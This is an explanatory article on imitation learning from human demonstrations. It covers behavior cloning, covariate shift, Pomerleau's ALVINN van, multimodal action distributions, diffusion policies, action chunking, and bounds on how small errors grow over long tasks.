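# Imitation learning from human decision-makers and how it fails in sequential decisions

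## What imitation learning is

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a skill by copying recorded examples of someone who already has it. The program might learn to drive from the logs of human drivers, or to hang up a shirt from the movements of a person operating a robot's arms. Engineers record what the person encountered and did, then fit a rule that gives similar actions in similar situations, without specifying a goal for the program to pursue. Imitation learning is also called "learning from demonstration" or "apprenticeship learning".

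Early imitation learning copied people, and much current work still does, but *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines the term more broadly, as learning from any proficient agent. The agent can be a program as well as a person. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (2026) lists human decision-makers, rules of thumb and exact optimization algorithms as possible sources. Imitation learning is widely used. A 2025 Stanford CS 224R lecture, *Imitation Learning*, cites robot-control models from Physical Intelligence, NVIDIA and Figure, and driving models from Waymo and Wayve.

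### Keeping a car in its lane

A driver has to keep a car in its lane for one minute while a computer records the steering wheel's position ten times a second. Each recording counts as one decision. The number of decisions in a run is called the horizon, written $H$, so here $H = 600$.

The state, $s_t$, is the condition of the world at step $t$. In driving, it includes the car's position in its lane, its heading and speed, the curve of the road, and the other traffic. The standard mathematics assumes that once the state and action are known, nothing earlier helps predict what comes next (the Markov property). Drivers and computers rarely have the full state. They have an observation, $o_t$, such as a camera image, which doesn't show a motorcycle hidden behind a truck or, in a single frame, how fast anything is moving. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation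 Learning*, notes that the same algorithms run on observations, though missing information may hurt performance, and that adding recent observations to the input can make up for some of it. Many authors write $s$ for both states and observations.

The action, $a_t$, is what the driver does at step $t$, here a steering angle. A reward, $r_t$, is a number that scores a single step. Suppose each step inside the lines earns 1 and each step outside earns 0. The return is the total over the run,

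$$G = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_H,$$

so a faultless minute has a return of 600, and a minute with five seconds over the line has 550. (Some authors give later rewards less weight.)

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It gives each action $a$ a probability in each situation, or state, $s$, written $\pi(a \mid s)$. On a gentle left-hand bend, a sensible policy might give probability 0.80 to steering slightly left, 0.19 to holding straight and 0.01 to steering right. Some policies put all the probability on one action. Today a policy is usually a neural network whose behavior depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The parameters are written together as $\theta$, and the policy as $\pi_\theta$.

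The demonstrator is the person whose driving is recorded. A demonstration is one recorded run, $(s_1, a_1, s_2, a_2, \dots, s_H, a_H)$. It contains no rewards, because nobody has scored the driver. The learner is the policy being trained.

### Fitting a policy to the record

The simplest way to use demonstrations is behavior cloning, which treats them as an ordinary set of questions with known answers. The engineer cuts all the runs into separate pairs of a state and an action, and looks for the policy that gives the recorded actions the highest probability:

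$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \ln \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

Here $M$ is the number of pairs, $s_i$ and $a_i$ are the state and action in pair $i$, and $\ln$ is the natural logarithm. The term $\pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability that the policy, with parameters $\theta$, gives to the action the demonstrator took. Dividing the sum by $M$ gives an average over the whole record. The expression $\arg\max_\theta$ means the value of $\theta$ that makes this average as large as possible, and $\theta^*$ is that value.

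Santana explains where the logarithm comes from. If the pairs were independent, the probability that a policy would produce every recorded action would be the product of the $M$ separate probabilities. A product of many thousands of numbers below one is too small for a computer to handle well. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum without changing the best $\theta$.

The logarithm also means that the objective heavily penalizes a policy for giving a recorded action a very low probability. An action given probability 0.9 adds about −0.11 to the sum, while one given 0.01 adds about −4.6, as much as some 44 actions at 0.9. For continuous steering angles, a common choice is a normal distribution with fixed variance, whose mean $\mu_\theta(s)$ is the network's output. Maximizing the log probability is then equivalent to minimizing the squared difference $(a - \mu_\theta(s))^2$ between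 the recorded and predicted angles.

### Why driving differs from labeling photographs

That argument assumes independence, which is false for driving because a policy's output affects its next input. A program that labels photographs can call a cat a dog without changing which photograph comes next. But if a driving policy steers a little too far left, its next image comes from a little further left, and the demonstrations may hold few images from that spot.

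Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the problem exactly. Let $\ell(s, \pi)$ be a penalty for disagreeing with the demonstrator in state $s$, let $d_{\pi^*}$ be the spread of states that the demonstrator's policy $\pi^*$ leads to, and let $d_\pi$ be the spread of states that the learner's own policy leads to. Behavior cloning minimizes

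$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\pi^*}}[\ell(s, \pi)],$$

the average penalty over the demonstrator's states. What matters on the road is

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\pi}}[\ell(s, \pi)],$$

the average over the learner's states. The difference between the two sets of states is covariate shift, and because of it the total cost of small mistakes can, in the worst case, grow with the square of the horizon. The second average is also much harder to minimize. Any change to the policy changes the states over which the average runs, and usually the only way to find out what those states are is to let the policy drive. When a task has a single decision, the two averages coincide and imitation is ordinary supervised learning, as *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* points out.

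Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) add three practical differences in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*. Demonstrations cost far more than labels on photographs, and an engineer can seldom reset a physical machine to an earlier state and let it try again. The learner's body may also differ from the demonstrator's, so a movement that is easy for a person may be impossible for a humanoid robot.

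### Why copy at all

Many tasks are easier to demonstrate than to score, so it can be hard to avoid these drawbacks by stating the goal and letting the computer work out how to reach it. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of highway driving. A driver weighs a safe following distance against a reasonable speed, the distance from the curb and from pedestrians, a slight preference for the middle lane, and a dislike of changing lanes too often. A reward function needs an exact weight for each of these. Abbeel and Ng wrote that they could drive competently but did not believe they could confidently specify such a function. People teach teenagers to drive by demonstrating, without specifying one.

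Later work supports them. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined the reward functions in 19 publications on training cars by reinforcement learning, most of them from leading conferences and journals, and found flaws in almost all of them. In 13 of the 19, the designers had rewarded a way of driving instead of its results, for instance by rewarding the car for staying near the center of the lane or penalizing it for changing lanes, though Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this classification involves some judgment. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. Designers are tempted to add such rewards and penalties partly because much of the value of a drive becomes clear only at the end, when the passenger has or has not arrived, which makes it hard to tell which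 of several thousand steering decisions deserves the credit.

Copying people is useful even when success is clearly defined. The board game Go has an unambiguous winner, yet the developers of AlphaGo, the program that beat a human master, first trained its policy on human games and then improved it by trial and error. Osa and colleagues explain that the human demonstrations narrow an enormous search. Copying has a further advantage with a real car, because learning by trial and error would mean making real driving errors.

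### ALVINN

The best-known early case is ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), which Dean Pomerleau built at Carnegie Mellon University to steer a converted Chevrolet van. His 1988 paper, *ALVINN*, reported training the first version on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads rather than on a person's driving, because it was hard to collect real footage of enough roads in enough conditions. The van then followed a 400-meter path through a wooded part of the campus at half a meter per second. Pomerleau already hoped to train the network on a human driver, but he recognized that examples of accurate driving would not be enough, because the network would also need examples of how to return to the center of the road after a mistake.

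By 1990, Pomerleau was training a neural network to steer a van by imitating a human driver. His paper *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes how a person drove the van at about 4 miles per hour for some five minutes while the on-board computer trained the network, with the latest camera image as input and the person's steering direction as the correct output. The network was tiny by today's standards, taking a 30 by 32 pixel image as input, with five internal units and 30 outputs for the possible directions. After this training, it could steer the van at up to 20 miles per hour, the vehicle's top speed, including on parts of the road it had not encountered in training.

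Five minutes of good driving was enough only because Pomerleau corrected for a problem he had foreseen. A competent driver stays near the middle of the road, so the recording has no examples of a van that has drifted toward the edge or of how to steer it back. Pomerleau had the computer create the missing examples by making 14 more images from each camera image, shifted sideways by up to 1.25 meters and rotated by up to 6 degrees, as if the van were somewhere else on the road. For each new image, the computer calculated the steering direction that would bring the van back to the point the driver had been heading for.

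Long straight stretches were also a problem, because a network trained only on straight road would lose its ability to steer through curves. Pomerleau therefore kept a store of 200 examples and replaced only 15 at a time.

The recovery examples were calculated using geometry rather than recorded from the driver. This was possible because a computer can calculate fairly well what a road looks like from a meter further left. No comparable formula gives the condition of a patient after a dose that the doctor did not give, and in most tasks where people now use imitation learning, the missing examples have to come from another source.

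### Four families of method

ALVINN is an example of behavior cloning, which uses supervised learning to fit a policy to recorded actions, without a reward function. The other approaches require different input from people.

In interactive imitation learning, the demonstrator takes part during training. The learner acts, the demonstrator gives the correct actions for the situations that result, and the policy is retrained on the enlarged dataset. The standard algorithm is DAgger, from Ross and colleagues.

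Inverse reinforcement learning uses a person's actions to infer the reward they are pursuing, then searches for a policy that achieves a high return under that reward. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe this as trying to learn why the demonstrator acts in a certain way, whereas behavior cloning tries to learn only how the demonstrator acts.

In standard reinforcement learning, the designer supplies a reward function and the policy improves through trial and error. This approach requires no demonstrator, but it requires a reward function that someone is willing to trust.

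The boundaries are not strict, as AlphaGo's mixture of copying and trial and error shows. Inverse reinforcement learning, despite its name, may not recover the true reward function. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* defines the task as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behavior, and begins by characterizing all the reward functions that would make a given policy optimal. Behavior alone may not be enough to single out one of them. Abbeel and Ng accept this limitation. Their algorithm looks for a policy whose record on the listed features (collisions, time in the middle lane and so on) comes close to the driver's, and it may never find the driver's true reward function. If the true reward is a weighted sum of those features, the policy does nearly as well as the driver, whatever the weights are.

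### What the person did and what should be done

Behavior cloning does not infer the person's purpose. Its formula includes the recorded action but not whether that action was good. Santana notes that the method assumes the demonstrator acts optimally. Human drivers overshoot turns, hesitate and jerk the wheel, and a perfect copy does the same. Pomerleau had to allow for such errors even in five minutes of careful driving. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, a companion paper on ALVINN, he replaced some of the stored examples at random to keep the driver's occasional steering errors from accumulating in the training set.

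Some methods correct for poor demonstrations or outperform the demonstrator, but they need more than copying, such as a reward or a judgment about which demonstrations to trust. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis state that imitation alone is not generally intended to outperform the person.

In the lane-keeping example, the objective favors copying the driver even when the driver makes a mistake. Suppose the driver glances at a phone for two seconds and the car drifts toward the shoulder. Those two seconds add 20 pairs to the record, each with the same weight as any other. On those pairs, a policy that steers back to the middle of the lane scores worse than one that drifts.

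## Recording demonstrations and fitting a policy

### What to record

The lane-keeping record held the car's state and a steering angle, sampled ten times a second. Most real recordings involve more choices about what to include, and engineers can rarely recover what they leave out.

The observations come from the machine's sensors. A robot may have several cameras, joint sensors and perhaps touch sensors in its fingers. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI* that these run at different rates, with different noise and delay. Every reading therefore needs its own time stamp. If a car travels at 20 meters per second and its camera images arrive a tenth of a second late, each steering angle is recorded with an image taken 2 meters further back. Gao and colleagues also want the record to include the observed outcome, since a closed gripper does not prove that the robot is holding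 the cup.

"Action" can mean the command the person sent or the movement that followed. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) plots both for a simulated robot arm that received 20 commands a second. The arm usually reached each commanded position about three steps, or 0.15 seconds, later than a perfect controller would have.

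A policy's performance also depends on whether its actions are positions or velocities. In *Diffusion Policy*, Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that their own policies did better with target positions, while the older methods they tested did better with velocities. They suspect that errors accumulate less with position commands. For example, an arm that moves 1 centimeter per second too fast is 10 centimeters off after ten seconds, while an arm sent to a target that is 1 centimeter off is still only 1 centimeter off.

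Recording demonstrations at a higher rate does not always produce a better policy. In *Learning Bimanual Manipulation via Action Chunking and Inter-Arm Coordination with Transformers* (2025), the operators of a two-armed robot moved slowly for precision while a computer recorded joint positions and images 50 times a second. The trained policy's output was sometimes unstable. The researchers attributed this to tiny variations in the joint values, so they reduced the data to 25 frames a second.

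People who operate a robot remotely often pause, and Chi and colleagues found that policies predicting one action at a time could get stuck at these points. Many engineers delete the pauses before training, but some tasks, such as pouring a liquid, need them.

People already drive cars and write messages, so a computer can record them doing so. Demonstrating a task to a robot requires a special interface, and Stanford CS 224R compares the usual ones. A demonstrator can move the robot's arm by hand, which is easy, but the person appears in the camera images. A remote controller avoids this but can add delay. Moving a second arm that the robot copies is also easy, but it requires twice the hardware.

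The record should also identify who gave each demonstration. Robomimic, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, includes demonstrations from one experienced operator and from several people of mixed skill. On its Square task, Lazzati and colleagues reached 85.4% success with the single operator's data and 75.2% with the mixed group's, although the mixed set is larger. The gap could come from differences in style, skill or both, but an engineer who knows who gave each demonstration can at least train on one person's data at a time and compare the results.

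Starting conditions need deliberate variety, because a hundred runs from the same spot cover little more ground than a few. In Push-T, a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target, Chi and colleagues used random starting positions for both the block and the robot's tool. For lane keeping, the engineer could vary the road, the weather, the traffic and the car's initial speed and position. Starting some runs near the edge of the lane would give real examples of steering back, of the kind that Pomerleau had to calculate. (Disturbing the driver in the middle of a run is a separate technique.)

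Finally, the engineer sets aside some demonstrations to check the fit. These should be whole runs, because two frames a twentieth of a second apart are nearly identical, and a policy trained on one and tested on the other would look better than it is.

### Averaging between strategies

Suppose a tree has fallen in the middle of a wide road. Half the drivers pass 1 meter to its left and half pass 1 meter to its right. Let $x$ be the policy's predicted position in meters as it passes, with left negative. The average squared error is

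$$\tfrac{1}{2}(x+1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(x-1)^2 = x^2 + 1.$$

Passing the tree on the left, at $x=-1$, or on the right, at $x=1$, gives an error of 2. Driving into it, at $x=0$, gives an error of 1, the lowest possible. Minimizing squared error always gives the mean of the recorded actions, and here no driver took that action. If 60% of drivers go left, the best prediction moves only to $x=-0.2$, where the car still hits the tree. Collecting more data or using a larger network does not help.

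Minimizing absolute error, $|x-a|$ for a recorded position $a$, gives the median instead. With 60% going left, the best prediction is $x=-1$, and the car passes safely. But with an even split, every position between the two groups has the same error, including the tree's. A normal distribution with adjustable spread doesn't solve the problem either. Its best fit to the even split has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so its most likely action is to hit the tree.

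Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced this failure in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*. "Multimodality" here means the demonstrations contain several distinct actions for the same observation. They built four simulated navigation tasks, with 2, 4, 16 and 16 valid routes, in which a policy received one image and had to predict the whole path. Regression, which predicts a single best value, failed every time on all four tasks.

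They then trained a surgical robot to grasp tissue in either of two ways while avoiding a delicate region. The policy trained by regression averaged the two grasps and again succeeded in 0% of runs. Another policy learned only one of the grasps but succeeded in 85% of runs. A policy can therefore do well without reproducing every demonstrated behavior, as long as it sticks to one of them.

### Discretized actions, mixtures and diffusion

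One solution is to divide the range of actions into bins and have the network assign each bin a probability. In the tree example, the bins around −1 and +1 get 0.5 each and the middle bin gets 0. The policy then picks a bin at random according to these probabilities, or takes the most likely one.

Bins lose some precision, and an action made of seven numbers with 20 bins each has 1.28 billion possible combinations. Many systems therefore predict the numbers one at a time, each given the ones already chosen, which takes only 140 probabilities. Stanford CS 224R lists the driving models Waymo EMMA and Wayve LINGO-2 as examples.

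A mixture keeps the actions continuous by using a weighted sum of several normal distributions. In the tree example, the network could output two, centered on −1 and +1 meters, each with weight 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1 meters. The probability of hitting the tree is then practically zero. But the engineer must choose the number of distributions in advance and may not know how many strategies the data contains.

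Diffusion policies avoid both bins and a fixed number of components. They turn random noise into an action through a series of small corrections. In training, the computer takes a recorded action $A_t$, adds random noise $\varepsilon^k$ of strength $k$, and has the network estimate that noise from the observation $O_t$, the noisy action and $k$. The loss, as Chi and colleagues define it, is the squared error of the estimate:

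$$\mathcal{L} = \left\lVert \varepsilon^k - \varepsilon_\theta(O_t,\; A_t + \varepsilon^k,\; k) \right\rVert^2$$

To choose an action, the computer starts with pure noise, $A_t^K$, and applies the following step $K$ times:

$$A_t^{k-1} = \alpha\left(A_t^{k} - \gamma\,\varepsilon_\theta(O_t, A_t^{k}, k) + z\right)$$

Each step subtracts part of the estimated noise and adds a little fresh noise, $z$. The numbers $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ set the size of the correction. The result of the last step, $A_t^0$, is the action.

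The loss is still squared error, so the network still estimates an average. But its input now includes the noisy action, so the average covers only the recorded actions that could plausibly have produced it. If the noisy position is 0.8 meters and the noise has a standard deviation of 3 meters, the driver could almost as easily have gone left as right, and the best estimate of the original position is 0.09 meters. If the standard deviation is 0.5 meters, the driver almost certainly went right, and the best estimate is 0.997 meters. The early steps, when the noise is large, therefore favor neither side strongly, and the later ones move the value toward whichever side it is already nearer, so a different random start can send the car to the other side of the tree.

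Diffusion policies are slower because each action requires several passes through the network. Chi and colleagues used 100 noise levels in training but only 10 steps when running the robot, which took 0.1 seconds on a desktop graphics card. Across 15 tasks, their policies improved on the previous best methods by an average of 46.9%. On a real-robot version of Push-T, their best policy succeeded in 95% of runs, compared with 20% for the best mixture policy.

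### How common the problem is

*Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) tested policies on 28 common benchmarks and found that diffusion's advantage does not come from people doing different things. It compared regression with flow policies, which are close relatives of diffusion that also turn noise into actions. Both used the same network designs, which had generally not been the case in earlier comparisons. Flow was more than 5% better on only a handful of tasks, mostly ones that needed high precision.

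On Tool Hang, a delicate assembly task, flow averaged 78% success and regression 58%. Pan and colleagues then replaced the human demonstrations with ones from a trained policy that always chose the same action in the same situation. This removed all disagreement among the demonstrations and narrowed the gap to 8 points, with flow at 72% and regression at 64%.

Pan and colleagues also had the flow policy sample 64 actions and carry out their average. Averaging would be disastrous at the tree, but on Tool Hang it lowered success only from 80% to 76%. They attribute most of flow's advantage to training with noise and refining the action in several steps, with the right answer supplied at each step during training. A simple policy, which predicts an action and then corrects it once, did about as well as flow without learning a distribution.

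Datres and colleagues reached a similar view by estimating how many distinct actions the demonstrations contain for each situation. Their estimate was about 1.0 for Libero, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks, and at most 1.07 for Push-T, which researchers have often used as an example of multimodality. For the tissue-grasping data, it was 1.5 over the next 10 actions and 2.3 over the next 30.

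Pan and colleagues suggest that demonstrations are too sparse to conflict directly. Two people rarely reach exactly the same situation, so a driver about to pass on the left may already be a little to the left. Regression can then learn a sharp switch between passing on the left and passing on the right.

However, averages over a whole dataset can hide a few important moments. A drive may contain an hour of ordinary road and one fallen tree, and Datres and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguity may be concentrated at branching points like the tree. City driving without a set route has many such points, since turning left and turning right can both be reasonable at a junction. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026) describes a diffusion policy that could represent both choices but drove inconsistently. Its developers added a regression output during training to make what the network learned more stable, and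 removed it for driving.

The hazard in the tree example is therefore real, but most robot benchmarks are not much like it. When the demonstrations mostly agree, regression is simpler and faster, and it often works just as well.

### Action chunks

Even a policy that can represent passing the tree on either side may fail if it chooses a side again at every step. It could steer left, then right a tenth of a second later, then left again. Chi and colleagues saw this in Push-T, where one earlier method kept switching between two ways around the block.

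An action chunk is a series of future actions that the policy predicts together and carries out before it looks again. Instead of $\pi(a_t \mid o_t)$, the network learns

$$\pi(a_t, a_{t+1}, \dots, a_{t+k-1} \mid o_t),$$

where $k$ is the length of the chunk. Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, used chunks to teach an inexpensive two-armed robot six difficult tasks. It could slot a battery or open a small condiment cup in 80 to 90% of attempts after only about ten minutes of demonstrations. Nearly all large robot policies since then have used chunks.

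However, the policy does not use new information while it carries out a chunk. A car moving at 20 meters per second travels 20 meters during a one-second chunk, even if something runs into the road. Engineers therefore often have the policy carry out only the first part of each chunk. Chi and colleagues got their best results on most tasks by carrying out 8 actions at a time, while Datres and colleagues typically did best by predicting around 10 and carrying out 2 to 5.

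### Why chunks help

Researchers usually give three reasons why chunks work: they keep a movement consistent, they require fewer decisions, so errors have fewer chances to build up, and they teach the network more useful features by making it predict further ahead. Lazzati and colleagues tested all three and found that none is an adequate explanation.

The main experiments used Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks with 50 successful human demonstrations each, recorded at 20 steps a second. Diffusion policies were trained to predict 20 actions from camera images and the arm's position. The same networks can act as a Markovian policy, which uses only the current observation, by carrying out one action before observing again, or use ordinary chunking by carrying out ten.

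They also ran the networks as delayed policies, which make a new prediction at every step but act on an old observation. With a delay of five steps, the action at step 100 is the sixth entry in the chunk predicted from the observation at step 95.

Before running any robots, Lazzati and colleagues trained on half the demonstrations and tried to predict the human actions in the other half. Surprisingly, older observations predicted the actions better than the current one at every delay below 18 steps, and observations about 10 steps (half a second) old predicted them best.

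The delayed policies also performed the tasks well. On Libero-90, a policy with a fixed delay of five steps succeeded in 94.0% of runs, compared with 89.2% for chunking and 68.9% for the Markovian policy. These are averages over 15 separately trained networks, with 40 runs per task for each network.

This result weakens the first two explanations. A delayed policy computes each action separately, so nothing forces consecutive actions to form a consistent movement. It also makes a decision at every step, so it does not reduce the number of decisions. Lazzati and colleagues also tested consistency by running the delays in the same order as a chunk, from zero to nine steps, but sampling every action independently. Success on Tool Hang was 75.2%, the same as with real chunks.

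Chunks limit the buildup of errors, and Lazzati and colleagues argue that they do so because the robot acts on an old observation. If a robot is gradually drifting into unfamiliar territory, its observation from a quarter of a second ago is a little more familiar than its current one. They prove that, under certain smoothness assumptions, chunks and delays have the same worst-case bound on error growth.

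As for better features, training on chunks helped a policy that carried out only the first action of each chunk, but it gave no meaningful advantage over training a network directly to act on an observation five steps old.

Delay explains only part of chunking's advantage, though. On four Robomimic tasks, using the single operator's demonstrations, a fixed delay was better than no delay but worse than chunking. The table gives the success rates that Lazzati and colleagues reported, in percent.

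| Task | Current observation only | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Can | 83.7 | 97.2 | 93.5 | 96.7 |
| Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 |
| Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

Lazzati and colleagues propose that chunking also benefits from what they call implicit ensembling, which a fixed delay lacks. An ensemble combines several models so that their separate errors partly cancel. A network that predicts 20 actions learns 20 relationships, one between an action and the current observation, one between an action and the observation before it, and so on. Carrying out a chunk uses these relationships in turn, while a fixed delay uses only one. To test the idea, they picked a random delay from zero to nine at every step. As the last column shows, this recovered most of what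 the fixed delay had lost on Can, Transport and Tool Hang, but only about a third on Square.

Ensembles of five separately trained networks did better still, raising success to 87.6% on Tool Hang and from 12.6% to 41.5% on Transport. Averaging the predictions from different delays made them more accurate, as expected of an ensemble, but success on Tool Hang was only 42.2%. Choosing among the delays at random worked far better, which canceling errors alone does not explain.

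Lazzati and colleagues repeated the comparison on a real Franka robot arm, which put a carrot in a bowl, took bread out of a toaster and put a piece of sushi in a cup. They collected 50 demonstrations per task, chose the chunk length and delays in advance, and ran each method 50 times. The Markovian policy did poorly and chunking did much better. A fixed delay made up much of the difference but did not generally match chunking. Random delays matched or beat chunking. All 50 runs started from the same arrangement of objects, so the test provides little evidence of how well the methods handle new starting conditions.

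They measured prediction error using the average of many sampled actions, which would be badly misleading if the policies were choosing between distinct strategies, such as the two ways around the tree. They checked and found that the predictions for a given observation generally formed a single cluster. This suggests that the main effect of chunks in these tasks was not to keep the robot from switching between two ways around an obstacle.

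### Human delay and memory

People take time to respond to what they see. Lazzati and colleagues cite evidence that people adjust visually guided movements about 2 to 10 times a second. A recording at 20 steps a second therefore pairs many actions with images that the person had not yet responded to.

The half-second result is consistent with this, but it does not measure reaction time. The arm's lag and the small amount of data may have contributed. On Libero-90, the gap between chunking and the Markovian policy shrank from 39 percentage points to 20 as the number of demonstrations per task rose from 10 to 50.

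Memory matters as well as delay. In one Libero task, the demonstrator reaches for a drawer handle, stops for several steps, perhaps to check the grip, and then pulls. The images during the pause are almost identical. Suppose the person always waits ten steps and pulls on the eleventh. A Markovian policy learns to pull with probability 1/11 at each step, so it pulls immediately 9% of the time and is still waiting after 30 steps about 6% of the time. A policy that acts on an observation from ten steps earlier can pull at the right time, because that observation shows the arm arriving at the handle. In the held-out demonstration that Lazzati and colleagues plotted, the Markovian and delayed policies had similar errors except around this pause, where the Markovian policy's error was much higher.

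People also remember what they have decided. Lazzati and colleagues imagine someone on a line of 1,000 positions who picks a direction at random and keeps going that way, always reaching an end within 1,000 steps. A policy that copies this person using only the current position has no record of the choice, so it wanders back and forth near the middle and reaches an end within 1,000 steps in only about 86% of runs.

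Still, this dependence on the past explains only part of the benefit of chunking. Across the Libero-90 tasks, Lazzati and colleagues found little correlation between how much an older observation improved predictions and how much chunking improved success.

When actions were recorded at 50 to 60 steps a second, delayed policies could no longer match chunking. Treating each group of five actions as one brought a large improvement. At that speed the computer records several actions for every adjustment the person makes, so consecutive actions belong together and consistency between them does matter. The two-armed robot described earlier recorded at 50 steps a second, so the finding about delays may not apply to systems like it.

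Lazzati and colleagues report that policies given the whole history usually perform very poorly. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, and a few dozen demonstrations cover almost none of them. A policy can also learn a misleading pattern from the history, such as repeating the person's last action regardless of the reason for it.

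## Estimating how small mistakes grow over a long task

After fitting a policy, an engineer knows how well it predicts demonstrations held back from training. What matters more is how much worse than the person it will do over a whole run. Lazzati and colleagues give the usual form of the link between the two:

$$\text{extra cost} \le C(H) \cdot \varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the policy's error on the demonstrator's states, and $C(H)$ measures how quickly mistakes build up over $H$ decisions. Since 2010, researchers have found that $C(H)$ can grow linearly, quadratically, or exponentially with $H$, depending on the task and the policy.

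Each step has a cost between 0 and 1, which works like a reward except that lower is better. In the lane-keeping example, the total cost is the number of steps spent outside the lines. The expected total cost of a policy $\pi$ over one run is $J(\pi)$.

### The quadratic bound

The classic result comes from Ross and Bagnell's *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Suppose the demonstrator always takes the same action in a given state. In the states the demonstrator reaches at step $t$, the learner picks a different action with probability $e_t$. The average of $e_1, \dots, e_H$ is $e$, the error rate an engineer would measure on held-out demonstrations.

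Until its first mistake, the learner has done exactly what the demonstrator would have done, so it is in the same states and pays the same costs. The probability that it has made a mistake by step $t$ is at most $e_1 + \dots + e_t$. After a mistake it may be somewhere the demonstrations never went, and the proof assumes the worst, a cost of 1 at every remaining step. The extra cost at step $t$ is therefore at most $e_1 + \dots + e_t$, which is no more than the full sum, $He$. Adding up all $H$ steps gives

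$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + \sum_{t=1}^{H} (e_1 + \dots + e_t) \le J(\pi^*) + eH^2.$$

One factor of $H$ counts the chances to make a first mistake, and the other counts the steps that the mistake can ruin.

For a worked example, let the error rate be 0.001 at every step, and let every step from the first mistake onward cost 1. The probability of a mistake by step $t$ is $1-(1-e)^t$, so the expected cost is

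$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\left(1-(1-e)^t\right) = H - \frac{(1-e)\left(1-(1-e)^H\right)}{e}.$$

This comes to 4.9 for $H = 100$ and 18.8 for $H = 200$, so doubling the length of the task almost quadruples the cost. For the one-minute drive, with $H = 600$, a policy that agrees with the driver 99.9% of the time has an expected cost of 149, equivalent to about a quarter of the minute. The growth slows in very long runs because a run of $H$ steps cannot cost more than $H$.

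The bound gives 10 and 40 for the two shorter runs, about twice the actual cost, because it allows for mistakes that come early. Suppose a policy goes wrong with probability 0.1 at the first of 100 steps and never afterward. Its average error rate is still 0.001, but its expected cost is 0.1 × 100 = 10, which equals the bound. If the same mistake came at the last step, the expected cost would be 0.1. Two policies with the same held-out error can differ a hundredfold in cost, which is a good reason to plot the error against the time step instead of reporting only an average.

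A later mistake seldom corrects an earlier one. Ross and colleagues cite a 2006 example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence, using each output as its next input. The formula for the number of wrong outputs fits a sequence of two symbols, where a mistake flips every later output until another mistake flips them back. With an error rate of 0.001, the formula gives 4.7 wrong outputs in 100, only slightly fewer than if later mistakes could never correct earlier ones.

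### Recoverability

Now suppose the policy is just as accurate as before, but the task lets the learner undo each mistake at once. Only the mistaken step adds to the cost, so the expected cost is $eH$, or 0.1 for $H = 100$ and 0.2 for $H = 200$.

Ross and colleagues measure this with a number, $u$. Take any state that the learner might reach, let it choose any one action there, and then give the demonstrator the controls for the rest of the run. The recoverability parameter $u$ is a limit on how much extra cost that single action can cause:

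$$Q^{\pi^*}(s,a) - Q^{\pi^*}(s,\pi^*) \le u$$

Here $Q^{\pi^*}(s,a)$ is the expected cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the demonstrator from then on, and $Q^{\pi^*}(s,\pi^*)$ is the expected cost of following the demonstrator throughout. If the effect of a mistake ends immediately, $u = 1$, but $u$ can be as large as $H$ if recovery is impossible. A driver who needs two seconds to return to the lane has $u = 20$.

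With this number, Ross and colleagues prove that

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,e'H,$$

where $e'$ is the learner's error rate on the states that the learner itself reaches. The proof compares a series of drives. The demonstrator drives the whole way in the first, the learner takes over for one step in the second and for two steps in the third, and so on until the learner drives the whole way. Each drive differs from the previous one in a single decision, which the learner makes in a state it reached by itself. If the learner disagrees with the demonstrator there, the cost rises by at most $u$. Adding the $H$ differences gives the bound.

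The table shows the expected extra cost when the error rate is 0.001 on both sets of states. The middle column is an upper limit.

| Decisions in the run | Undone at once | Two seconds to recover | No way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 2 | 4.9 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 4 | 18.8 |
| 600 | 0.6 | 12 | 149 |

Behavior cloning measures $e$, but the bound depends on $e'$. In driving, $u$ can be small because its definition puts a competent driver back in control after a mistake, who can usually recover. A network that has never trained on images from the edge of the lane may be wrong there almost every time. Its $e'$ could therefore be far larger than 0.001, and a small $u$ would help little. DAgger, covered in the next section, gets its linear bound by training on the learner's own states, which lowers $e'$.

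### Linear growth with the logarithmic loss

The quadratic bound holds the error rate fixed as the task gets longer, but longer demonstrations provide more data. A hundred runs of 600 steps contain 60,000 decisions, compared with 10,000 for a hundred runs of 100 steps. If the same rule governs every step, the extra decisions should make the learner more accurate.

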